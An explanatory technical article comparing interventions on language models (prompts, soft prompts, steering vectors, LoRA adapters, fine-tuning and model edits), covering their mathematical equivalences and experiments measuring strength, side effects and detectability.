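# Where to intervene on a language model: strength, side effects and detectability of changes to inputs, embeddings, activations, adapters and weights

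## Where can a language model be changed, and how are the effects measured?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. After training, developers and users often want the model to behave differently, for example to use a more formal tone or to refuse requests it used to answer. They can make such changes in five places, called *intervention surfaces*. The most familiar is the prompt, the text the model receives. People who run the model on their own machines can also change the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the prompt), the activations (the vectors that pass from layer to layer), an adapter (a small trained add-on) or the weights themselves. The *original model* is the model before the change.

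Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works* that researchers have mostly studied such methods in isolation, with different assumptions and tests. To compare places to intervene on a model, we need to ask the same questions about each: how far a change shifts the behaviour it targets, what else it alters, and who could notice it.

### One prompt, from text to probabilities

One example is the prompt "The capital of France is" given to Qwen3-8B, an openly released model from Alibaba. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the model's 36 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, vocabulary of 151,936 entries and 8.19 billion weights.

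Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words from the vocabulary. Each token has a row of 4,096 numbers in a table called the embedding matrix. A five-token prompt becomes five vectors, one per position.

Each vector is the starting value of a *residual stream*, a running total for that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and, at any point, equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a vector added at a middle layer can still have an effect at the last layer.

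Every layer makes two additions. In simplified form, following Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with x for the stream at one position:

m = x + Attention(x and the streams at all earlier positions)

new x = m + MLP(m)

Attention moves information between positions. It assigns percentages to the current and earlier positions, averages their vectors using those percentages as weights, and passes the result through learned matrices. This is how information about "France" can reach the position of "is". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. One matrix expands the 4,096 numbers to 12,288, a nonlinear function acts on each, and another matrix, the down-projection, brings the result back to 4,096. Most current models also rescale the vector before each of these blocks.

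After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into 151,936 scores, one per vocabulary entry. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total to give probabilities. Only the last position determines the next token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole prompt. The software draws a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

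### The five surfaces on that path

A prompt changes which tokens enter the model. At each position, the prompt writer chooses one of 151,936 vocabulary entries, or about 17 bits per token, and has no numbers to set.

The next place to intervene is the embeddings. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained *soft prompts*, which are input vectors that gradient descent adjusts while the model's weights stay frozen. These vectors need not match any row of the embedding matrix. Twenty of them in Qwen3-8B would hold 81,920 numbers. Fewer vectors can be enough. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, reports that the performance of Google's T5-XL levelled off at five vectors and about 20,000 numbers.

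*Activation steering* acts inside the layers while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. For one layer, the vector has 4,096 numbers, and a multiplier sets its strength.

An adapter of the common *LoRA* type leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, whose shared inner dimension is the rank. On a single down-projection in Qwen3-8B, a rank-8 LoRA has 131,072 numbers to train. Changing that matrix outright frees about 50.3 million, and *full fine-tuning* frees all 8.19 billion. *Model editing*, a calculated change to a few matrices that aims at one stored fact or behaviour, also belongs to the weight surface. (Xu and colleagues write steering, LoRA and weight updates as cases of one affine formula, so the borders are softer than the names suggest.)

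*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight functional criteria for such methods. Reliability means stable behaviour across repeated trials and similar inputs, generalization means transfer to settings absent from training, and specificity means little spillover into unrelated behaviour. The others are compute efficiency, data efficiency, composability (whether several changes combine without interfering), usability and reversibility. The lower eight rows of the table give the paper's ratings, where + marks a strength commonly demonstrated in the literature, 0 marks mixed or thin evidence, and − marks a known limitation.

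| | Prompt | Input embeddings | Activations | Adapter | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical method | written instruction | soft prompt | steering vector from average differences | LoRA | full fine-tuning |
| Numbers to set in Qwen3-8B | none; a choice of tokens | 81,920 (20 vectors) | 4,096 (one layer) | 131,072 (rank 8, one matrix) | 8.19 billion |
| Acts on | requests that include it | requests that include it | all tokens, or chosen ones, while switched on | all tokens while loaded | all tokens of all requests |
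| Undone at once? | yes | yes | yes | yes, by unloading it | only by reloading the original |
| Access needed | text input | vector input; gradients for training | internals of the running model | weights and gradients, or a hosted fine-tuning service | as for an adapter, with far more memory |
| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + | + |
| Generalization | 0 | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | − |
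| Compute efficiency | + | + | + | + | − |
| Data efficiency | + | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Composability | + | + | 0 | + | − |
| Usability | + | − | 0 | − | − |
| Reversibility | + | + | + | + | − |

Ostermann and colleagues call their assessments "indicative rather than definitive", and some are debatable. They mark full fine-tuning as irreversible, but an operator who kept the original model file can reload it in minutes. The operator cannot easily switch the change on and off between requests, however. They also give LoRA a plus for composability, but elsewhere in the paper they describe cleanly combining several LoRA modules as challenging.

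The specificity row matters most here because it comes closest to a rating of side effects. Steering gets a plus in that row partly because one method lost only 2–4% on a general knowledge test. That is narrow evidence, and the broader measurements in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) favour prompting instead.

### Strength, side effects and detectability

*Strength* is how far an intervention moves the behaviour it targets. Researchers usually measure it by having the changed model answer ordinary instructions and a second model grade the answers. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, scoring each answer 0 if it showed no sign of the target concept, 1 if it partly expressed the concept and 2 if it clearly did. Grading finished text can understate strength, because a model pushed into gibberish may score low even though its tendency towards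 the target behaviour has changed a lot.

Xu and colleagues avoid this by scoring ready-made text instead of generating it. They take two answers to the same request, such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review, and measure the model's preference as the log-probability of the glowing one minus that of the scathing one. They use the pair's combined probability as a proxy for the model's ability to write a sensible review at all. This method assumes that preference and competence are independent, which may not hold for every concept.

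A *side effect* is any other change in behaviour or ability. Yang and colleagues measure it as the difference from the original model on the same prompts, using eleven scores. These include fluency, which the judge again rates from 0 to 2, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects. Two others come from a safety test and measure how often the model answers harmful requests unsafely and how often it refuses harmless ones. They rescale each score to its natural range and average the losses, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

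Such an average can hide large changes because it counts gains as negative losses, which offset losses elsewhere. A model that starts refusing everything improves on harmful requests and worsens on harmless ones, so its average across the two may barely change.

Fact editing has its own measure of side effects, *locality*, which is the share of questions about other facts that the model answers as it did before the edit. If someone edits a model to place a company's headquarters in a new city, the model's answers about the company's founder and competitors should not change.

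A more general yardstick compares whole probability distributions. For the original model's distribution P₀ and the changed model's P₁ over possible outputs y, the *KL divergence* is

KL(P₁‖P₀) = Σ P₁(y) · log(P₁(y) / P₀(y)).

KL divergence is zero when the two models' output distributions match and grows as they differ more. If the original model answers "yes" and "no" with equal probability and the changed one answers "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9·log(1.8) + 0.1·log(0.2), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so the direction matters. KL divergence does not distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, so it mixes strength with side effects on prompts where the behaviour ought to change, and measures only side effects on unrelated prompts.

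*Detectability* is how reliably a specified observer, with stated access, can tell that an intervention took place and what it was. It depends on what the observer can access. An auditor with copies of the old and new weight files can find any change to the weights by comparing them, but will find nothing if the operator has only added a steering vector at run time. A customer who sees only outputs can't compare the weights and has to infer any intervention from the outputs.

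*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the customer's problem as a hypothesis test, where the null hypothesis is that the model's parameters have not changed. A false positive is an alarm without a change, and a false negative is a missed change. Taken literally, this definition would not count a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) as a change, because it alters the model's behaviour but not its parameters. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) instead ask whether every prompt still produces the same distribution of responses as before, a definition that can cover all five surfaces.

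They score a detector by its ROC AUC, the chance that it gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen comparison with a changed model than to one with an unchanged model. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. They also report the smallest change that a detector reliably catches. Their own detector needs the log probabilities of output tokens, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. It also detects that something changed but doesn't identify what, and detectability as defined here includes both.

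### Why one setting per method is not enough

Most interventions have an adjustable setting, such as the multiplier on a steering vector, the scale of an adapter or the number of training steps. Increasing it usually increases both strength and side effects, and the *trade-off curve* plots one against the other.

Two hypothetical methods, A and B, both make a model write more formally. At low, middle and high settings, A reaches strengths of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 with side effects of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12. B reaches the same strengths with side effects of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.20. A has smaller side effects at every strength, and at 0.4 they are half of B's. But if an experimenter tests A only at its high setting and B only at its low one, A will have three times the strength and three times the side effects of B. A reader will then wrongly conclude that A is the more powerful method and B the gentler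 one.

Two methods' curves can also cross, in which case the better method depends on the strength needed. For example, a method C with side effects of 0.01 at strength 0.4 and 0.30 at strength 1.2 has smaller side effects than A at the lower strength but much larger ones at the higher strength.

The strength of a written prompt can't be adjusted continuously, so a prompt usually appears as a single point. The fair test is whether another method's curve reaches the same strength with less damage. Yang and colleagues compare methods this way, though for some tests they fix one setting per method, choosing the one with the best harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance to the instruction and fluency. That is a reasonable way to choose a setting, but the score combines strength with damage and leaves out mathematics, knowledge and refusals.

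### Three meanings of "direct"

A change to a language model can be "direct" in at least three different senses. A single ranking by directness, with prompts at one end and weights at the other, may therefore be misleading.

One is *nearness to the output layer*. A vector added after the last layer passes through only the final rescaling and the unembedding, so it works much like adding a fixed bonus to the scores of certain words. A vector added at layer 5 also passes through all the later layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes inspecting intermediate cases by multiplying the residual stream at any layer by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens already score highest. The same layer number can be at different relative depths in different models. Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20 in two Gemma 2 models, which is 77% of the way up the smaller model and 48% of the way up the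 larger. Prompts and soft prompts are furthest from the output layer, and when they come at the start of the text they can affect the next token only through attention.

Interventions can also be ordered by their *number of free parameters*. This gives a different order, since a steering vector with 4,096 numbers has far fewer parameters than a soft prompt of twenty vectors but acts closer to the output.

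Interventions also differ in the *share of tokens and inputs they affect*, which can vary even within one surface. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) contrasts ordinary steering vectors, which act at every newly generated token, with representation finetuning (ReFT), a trained method that edits activations only at the tokens of the user's prompt.

In practice, these properties don't always go together. A steering vector at the last layer is as close to the output as an activation change can be, has few parameters, and may affect every token. An edit to one fact in a middle layer can change a matrix of 50 million numbers but is meant to affect only a handful of questions. Full fine-tuning changes the most parameters, across all layers, and has the widest reach.

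The central question is whether a more direct change, in any of these three senses, is stronger, does more damage or is easier to detect. The intuitive answer is yes for all three outcomes. That answer combines nine separate claims, one for each pairing of a sense with an outcome, and some may be true while others are false.

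## Are these really different interventions, or one change written in several places?

Suppose an engineer wants a model to write more formally. She could add a steering vector to the residual stream or train a LoRA, and both might produce the same activations on the prompts she tests. If they did so on every prompt, there would be little point in comparing their strength and side effects. Some interventions on different surfaces are mathematically identical for a given input, and the same mathematics shows on which other inputs they differ.

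### One formula for vectors, adapters and weights

Much of a transformer's arithmetic consists of multiplying a vector h by a matrix W and adding a fixed vector b, called the bias:

h′ = Wh + b

Xu and colleagues write three kinds of intervention as changes to W and b:

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Here ΔW and Δb are the changes, and the multipliers m₁ and m₂ set their size. Subtracting the original output leaves the shift that the intervention causes:

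Δh = m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb

A steering vector v changes only b, because (Wh + b) + mv is the same as Wh + (b + mv). A LoRA leaves b alone and restricts ΔW to a low-rank product BA. Local fine-tuning, which is ordinary training confined to a few matrices, may change every entry of both W and b. (When Xu and colleagues turned up the multipliers, the three forms also gave similarly shaped curves of preference and competence.)

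In many models, adding a steering vector v to the residual stream after a layer is exactly the same as giving the MLP's down-projection a bias of v, because the layer adds the MLP's output to the stream unchanged. Gemma models rescale that output first, so the two differ there. A bias also acts at every token, whereas an operator can add a steering vector at only some tokens.

A two-dimensional example shows how the forms differ. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and let b be zero. The steering vector (0.5, 0) turns the input (1, 2) into (1.5, 2). A rank-one LoRA with the column B = (0.25, 0) and the row A = (0, 1) adds a quarter of the input's second coordinate to its first. At (1, 2) this adds 0.5, so the LoRA also gives (1.5, 2), and a test on this input alone can't distinguish the two.

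At (1, 0) the steering vector gives (1.5, 0), but the LoRA changes nothing, because it adds a quarter of the second coordinate, which is zero. At (1, −2) the LoRA subtracts 0.5 from the first coordinate, while the steering vector adds 0.5. The matrix update m₁ΔWh depends on the input h, so it can act strongly on some inputs and not at all on others, while the fixed vector m₂Δb makes the same shift at that layer every time.

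The LoRA is more flexible than the steering vector. A different LoRA, with B = (0.5, 0) and A = (1, 0), matches the steering vector at both (1, 2) and (1, 0), because the first coordinate is 1 in both. A LoRA can therefore reproduce a fixed vector on any set of inputs that share a constant component, but a fixed vector can't reproduce a LoRA whose shift varies between inputs.

### Small weight changes as activation shifts

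The formula covers one matrix at a time, but an MLP has several, with a nonlinear function between them. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare fine-tuning such an MLP with shifting the activations around it. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use a gated version, in which two matrices expand h separately:

y = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry, φ is the nonlinear function and W_d is the down-projection. If fine-tuning changes the three matrices slightly, the output shifts by approximately

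(ΔW_d)m + W_d[φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)],

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If we leave the weights alone and add a small vector δ to h before the MLP, the output shifts by approximately

W_d[φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g δ) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u δ)].

The expressions in square brackets have the same form, and they match if W_g δ = ΔW_g h and W_u δ = ΔW_u h. The term (ΔW_d)m, which comes from changing the down-projection, has no counterpart in the second expression.

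Both expressions are first-order. They ignore products of small changes, so they are less accurate for larger changes. For example, if every vector and matrix is the number 1 and φ returns its input, then y = 1. Raising W_g and W_u by 10% each makes y 1.21, and the first-order estimate is 1.20. Doubling both makes y 4, but the estimate is 3. Adila and colleagues describe their result as local and warn that it may break for large changes.

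In an earlier blog post, *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, Adila and Cooper point out that a shift added before the MLP would have to reproduce (ΔW_d)m at every token, which is rarely possible. A shift added after the MLP comes after all its nonlinear steps, so a freely chosen one can reproduce any change in the MLP's output. But the block's output also contains the residual stream that bypassed the MLP. Adila and colleagues found that across the layers of a Llama model, the MLP's output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the block's output. They conclude that the best place to add the shift is after the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream.

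This advantage applies only to shifts that depend on the input, because a fixed vector has the same effect whether it is inserted before or after the addition. The later site provides more information from which to compute the shift. Adila and Cooper give the extreme case of a down-projection filled with zeros. The MLP then outputs zero for every input, so an adapter that receives only this output can produce only a constant, while an adapter after the addition still receives the whole stream. This argument is stronger evidence than the 40–70% figure, which compares the sizes of outputs rather than the sizes of the changes that fine-tuning makes to them.

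The adapters that Adila and colleagues trained depend on the input in this way, which makes them closer to a LoRA on the residual stream than to a classic steering vector. They placed one after every block in four models of one to eight billion parameters and tested them on six reasoning and comprehension benchmarks. Average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with about 0.04% of the parameters. LoRA was less accurate than these adapters on the two smallest models but more accurate on Qwen3 4B, where it scored 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and the adapters scored 0.9 points below it.

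They also trained a version with one fixed vector per layer, which can't respond to the input. On Llama-3.2-1B it scored an average of 2.6 points below full fine-tuning, compared with 0.2 for the input-dependent adapters, and on Qwen3 4B it scored 3.4 below, compared with 0.9. Much of the loss probably comes from having so few parameters, because rank-one adapters, which do respond to the input, also fell short by 2.8 and 2.4 points on the two models.

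Similar accuracy doesn't mean that the adapters made the same change as fine-tuning. Adila and Cooper computed the exact difference between the fine-tuned and original activations at each layer, which by construction reproduces the fine-tuned model when added to the original activations. When they replaced this difference with its best linear approximation, the resulting model often had a larger KL divergence from the fine-tuned model than ReFT, the older trained method for editing activations. Yet linear adapters trained directly on the tasks did well, which suggests that they reached similar scores by changing the activations in a different way.

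Some changes require both fine-tuning a block's weights and adapting its output. Consider a simplified block that outputs x + wF(x), where F turns negative numbers into zero and w is a weight equal to 1. It maps 1 to 2 and −1 to −1. Suppose the task requires 3 and −2 instead. Fine-tuning w can produce the 3 but can't change the −1, because F is zero there. A linear adapter after the block multiplies both outputs by the same factor, so the factor of 1.5 that turns 2 into 3 also turns −1 into −1.5. Setting w to 0.5 and then doubling the output gives both targets. In real models, training both together gave uneven gains. On a set of school mathematics problems, Gemma 3 1B scored 24.4% with both changes and 23.8% with a LoRA alone, while Llama-3.2-1B scored 31.1% with both and 31.8% with a LoRA alone.

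### Turning a LoRA into a steering vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use the same approximation to convert existing adapters into fixed vectors. They multiply a LoRA by a strength s and ask how fast each activation changes as s rises from zero. For an input x and a layer's activation h,

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s,

with the derivative taken at s = 0. This derivative is a vector in activation space, but it differs from input to input. To get a single steering vector they average it over a set of prompts, which minimises the squared error.

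The conversion therefore has two sources of error. The first is curvature, meaning that the activation may not change in proportion to s. Kunda and colleagues bound this error by half the size of the second derivatives times s², so the bound quadruples when the strength doubles. The second is averaging the derivative over inputs. The two-dimensional LoRA above has no curvature, but its derivative is (0.5, 0) at the input (1, 2) and zero at (1, 0). The average is (0.25, 0), which is half the intended shift at the first input and an unwanted shift at the second.

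They tested the method on three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic, sophisticated language. For each style, they trained LoRAs in three models on about 10,000 synthetic answers. They tested the styles alone and in every combination, and a classifier judged whether the outputs showed the requested style. The converted vectors, added at a single layer, produced it 42.6% of the time. A variant that trains extra correction terms to reduce the curvature reached 46.4%, and the best of five other steering methods reached 30.3%. Most of the gain came from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On Gemma-4-E2B, the converted vectors were only about half a point ahead.

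The LoRAs did far better, at 78.2%, or 79.9% with the correction terms. But they acted at all layers and the vectors at only one, so the gap overstates what the conversion loses. With the plain conversion, bullet points fell from 94.3% to 63.5%, and analogies fell further, from 74.2% to 20.2%. This may be because a good analogy depends on the question, while a fixed vector is the same for every question.

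### Moving one token instead of adding another

A prompt adds tokens and changes no weights or biases, so it seems not to fit the formula. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats it as activation steering in which each token gets its own shift, which a constant vector can't reproduce. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves a narrower but exact result about a single attention head, one of the units that move information between positions.

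For the current token, the head gives each available position j a weight a_j and a value vector v_j, and outputs the weighted average Σa_j v_j / Σa_j. The weight is exp(q·k_j/√d), where q is the current token's query, k_j is position j's key, and d is the dimension of both vectors. An extra prompt token p adds a_p v_p to the numerator and a_p to the denominator.

Zhu and Zhu get the same output without the extra prompt token p by moving the vector of an existing token t. After the move, t must have the combined weight of t and p, and a value equal to the weighted average of theirs. Suppose t has weight 1 and value 0, p has weight 3 and value 4, and all other tokens together have weight 4 and average value 1. With p, the output is (0 + 12 + 4)/8 = 2. Without p, but with t moved to weight 4 and value 3, the output is (12 + 4)/8, which is also 2.

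The required displacement is

r = [a_p/(a_t + a_p)] · (h_p − h_t) + c·z,

where h_p and h_t are the two tokens' activations. The first part moves t's value to the right place. The vector z is a direction that has no effect on the value but does affect the weight, and the number c sets the weight to the right total. The theorem requires such a direction to exist.

It also holds fixed the layer, the query and the activations of the other context tokens. A different query can break the match. Suppose the next token's query lowers p's weight from 3 to 1 and leaves the other weights, including the moved token's, unchanged. The prompt would now give (0 + 4 + 4)/6, or about 1.33, while the moved token would still give 2.

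Zhu and Zhu show that this error is at most

min{D, D(2‖Δk‖ + ‖W_K r‖)ρ / (4√d)}.

D is the largest distance between any two of the original values, Δk is the difference between the keys of p and t, and W_K r is the change in t's key. ρ is the distance from the new query to the set of queries for which the proof guarantees an exact match. That set is large because the query can change freely in all but one or two of its d dimensions without leaving it. Outside the set, the bound grows in proportion to ρ until it reaches D.

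Longer prompts are harder to match because each additional token, like each additional steered position, can add another direction in which the query must not change. On 100 examples with the open model OLMo 3 7B, the error at the attention output tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens and the number of steered tokens. These measurements included positional encoding and normalisation, which the proof leaves out. The theorem derives an activation shift from a prompt token, but doesn't imply that a prompt exists for every shift.

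### Context as a temporary change of weights

Prompts can also be translated into weight changes. The translation came out of research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any training. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider the first matrix W of the MLP that follows an attention layer. Let a be the attention output without the context and a + δ the output with it. Then the update

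ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

has exactly the effect of the context, because (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). It has rank one and, measured by the sum of its squared entries, it is the smallest update that works. In the two-dimensional example, with a = (1, 2) and δ = (0.5, 0), ΔW has the top row (0.1, 0.2) and zeros below. It gives a third way to turn (1, 2) into (1.5, 2). The table lists how far each method shifts the first coordinate.

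| Input | Steering vector (0.5, 0) | LoRA with B = (0.25, 0), A = (0, 1) | Smallest matrix update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| (2, −1) | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

A real transformer's residual stream also carries δ around the MLP, so an exact translation needs an added vector as well as the matrix update. Dherin and colleagues compare the vector to steering and the matrix update to rank-one fact edits. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any token position and any block.

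The update is implicit because the model never computes it and its stored weights stay the same. The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained network, so it can't by itself explain why trained models learn from examples. But it does show that a context and a weight change can have the same effect on a token.

Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extend the proof to gated MLPs and to all layers of a model in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. They tested it on Gemma 3 1B with a prompt asking for a Mars weather forecast by an annoyed robot. They removed the prompt and calculated new weights for every layer before each new token. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model always predicted the same token as the original model with the prompt. With the less precise 16-bit format common in practice, agreement fell to 87.5%,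 and a more stable version of the calculation brought it back to 100%. The method saves no computation, because calculating the new weights requires running the original model with the full prompt.

A useful patch would have to stay the same from token to token. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, derive the best fixed approximation. For a vector it is the average of the token-by-token shifts, much like the average differences behind ordinary steering vectors, and for a matrix it is a least-squares fit. They built such patches for Gemma 3 1B and compared the patched model with the original model given the instruction as a prompt:

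| Task | Original with prompt | Patched, no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recalling 32 invented word pairs | 100% | 91% |

Patches for the invented pairs did much worse when the questions used a different template from the patch's training examples. A fixed patch can encode an instruction like "add these numbers", which requires the same operation every time. The fixed patch lost much of the prompt's effect when the task was naming capitals, where each country needs a different answer.

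### Where the match ends

Every exact match described here between prompts and other surfaces holds only for a specific input. A single vector or matrix used for all inputs is generally an approximation, and its quality depends on how much the required shift varies between inputs.

This is harder across multiple layers. Zhu and Zhu's theorem doesn't extend to a full run of the model, because steering one layer changes the queries and context activations at later ones. Goldwaser and colleagues cover all the layers, but only by calculating each layer's patch after fixing the one before it.

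When the two models generate freely, a single different token leaves them continuing different texts. In the Gemma experiment, Goldwaser and colleagues made the patched model continue with the original model's token whenever the predictions differed. Their agreement rates therefore apply to single token predictions, not to whole answers that each model wrote independently.

The choice of surface thus limits which changes are possible. A fixed vector can't vary with the input, a rank-8 LoRA can shift a layer's output in at most eight independent directions, and a change to the MLP alone can't rescale the stream that bypasses it. Within those limits, the effects depend on the particular change. If two interventions give the same output probabilities on every prompt, they have the same strength and side effects by definition, even if one is a vector and the other a matrix.

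An intervention's distance from the output layer doesn't determine its effects either. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight updates reproduce the effect of the same context, and that in theory changing the last layer alone could reproduce all of it, although this causes numerical problems in practice. Interventions with identical outputs can still differ in how detectable they are, because some observers can also inspect the weights.

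## Which surface gives the most control for the least damage?

Unless two interventions are mathematically identical, only experiments can show which does less damage at a given strength. The broadest experiment so far used SteerScope, a test suite that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026. None of the nineteen activation steering methods they tested was stronger than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage. Some of the same methods had outperformed prompting on an earlier benchmark, AxBench. The results differ mainly because SteerScope measures many more kinds of damage.

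### AxBench and its score

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on a single task. The changed model had to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept (C), how closely it related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

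3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or zero if any rating is zero.

Prompting averaged 0.894 and a difference-of-means vector averaged 0.239. Another language model wrote the prompt for each concept. The ratings are noisy. When five people each rated 30 steered answers, their scores correlated at only 0.57 with one another, and the judge's scores correlated at 0.58 with theirs.

Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation down into many separate features, also did badly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute part of this to a poor choice of features. They matched features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned each one's strength separately. Steering with these features came close to LoRA's score but still trailed prompting. They add that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train chat models to follow written instructions. That training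 probably explains much of prompting's success, but it doesn't give someone using a chat model a reason to discount that success.

By 2026 newer steering methods had overtaken prompting on this measure. *Steer Like the LLM* introduced the strongest, A-PSR, which learns to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations at every layer and varies its strength from token to token. On layer-20 concepts from AxBench, A-PSR scored 0.871 with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, compared with 0.731 for prompting. With the 9-billion-parameter model it scored 1.120, compared with 1.075. It scored higher because it expressed the concept more strongly, but the smaller model's answers were noticeably less relevant.

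The harmonic mean can hide such an exchange. An answer rated 1 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency scores 1.5, and so does one rated 2, 1 and 2. The score also does not measure whether the model can still do arithmetic.

### What SteerScope added

Yang and colleagues kept AxBench's task and judging instructions and tested 23 methods, using 500 concepts and the 2B and 9B instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2. Eight methods compute a steering intervention without optimising it, nine train one directly, and two use an auxiliary network to generate one from a description of the concept. The other four are LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompt. The study included no soft prompts or model edits, so the results don't cover the input embeddings.

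Of the fifteen metrics, one measures strength and eleven measure side effects. The remaining three cover transfer to other languages, the amount of training data a method needs and its sensitivity to which examples it gets. Besides relevance and fluency, the side-effect metrics cover language understanding, general knowledge, easy mathematics, compliance with format instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests. The composite is

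(1/11) × the sum over all eleven metrics of (original score − changed score) / range.

The range is 2 for relevance and fluency and 1 for everything else, so a fall in relevance from 1.9 to 1.5 counts as 0.2, the same as a fall in mathematics accuracy from 50% to 30%. The sign flips for metrics where a lower score is better. To save computing time, they ran the expensive tests on 50 of the concepts, and trained and tested full fine-tuning on only 20.

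They also ran most adjustable methods at fourteen strengths and plotted the trade-off curve. They applied each strength to every concept, but different concepts may need different strengths, so an operator who tuned the strength for each concept could probably do somewhat better than these curves show.

### The main result

At its selected setting, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12 respectively.

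Most of that damage would not have shown up in AxBench. Yang and colleagues also report how much relevance and fluency A-PSR loses at the same settings on 50 concepts. Together, these losses would add about 0.025 to the composite on the 2B model and 0.014 on the 9B model. If the 50 concepts are typical, roughly three quarters of the damage on the 2B model and nearly nine tenths on the 9B model is to other abilities.

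For most adjustable methods, strength and damage rose together. Trained interventions generally had better trade-offs than those computed from activation statistics or taken from existing features, possibly because training penalises bad answers, while taking a difference between averages does nothing to limit damage.

Giving eleven metrics equal weight is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues drew a million random weightings and checked whether any other method was both stronger and less damaging than the prompt. When all possible weightings were equally likely, at least one method was in 0.17% of draws on the 2B model and 0.08% on the 9B model. When the draws favoured weightings concentrated on a few metrics, the figures rose to 11% and 8%. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities may therefore find an intervention that is stronger than the prompt and does less damage.

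Some steering settings were stronger than the prompt but more damaging. A user who needs the extra strength may accept the damage, so the result does not show that prompting is always best. Some weak interventions slightly improved other abilities. On the 2B model, they raised accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test, and reversing the steering direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This suggests that the injected concept interacts with the tested ability, because a generic effect of weak interventions would not depend on their direction.

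### Damage per point of strength

For the 50 concepts, the tailored prompt on the 2B model raised concept expression by 0.957 points and lowered relevance by 0.111, a loss of about 0.12 points of relevance for each point gained.

| Method | Surface | Concept gain, 2B | Relevance lost, 2B | Ratio, 2B | Ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
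| LoRA | adapter | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| A-PSR | activations | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Fixed one-line prompt | prompt | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Full fine-tuning | full weights | 1.173 | 0.685 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Difference-of-means vector | activations | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The methods do not rank by depth of access, which would put the two activation methods between the prompts and LoRA. LoRA has a lower ratio than A-PSR on the smaller model but a higher one on the 9B model, and the difference-of-means vector does worse than full fine-tuning on both models.

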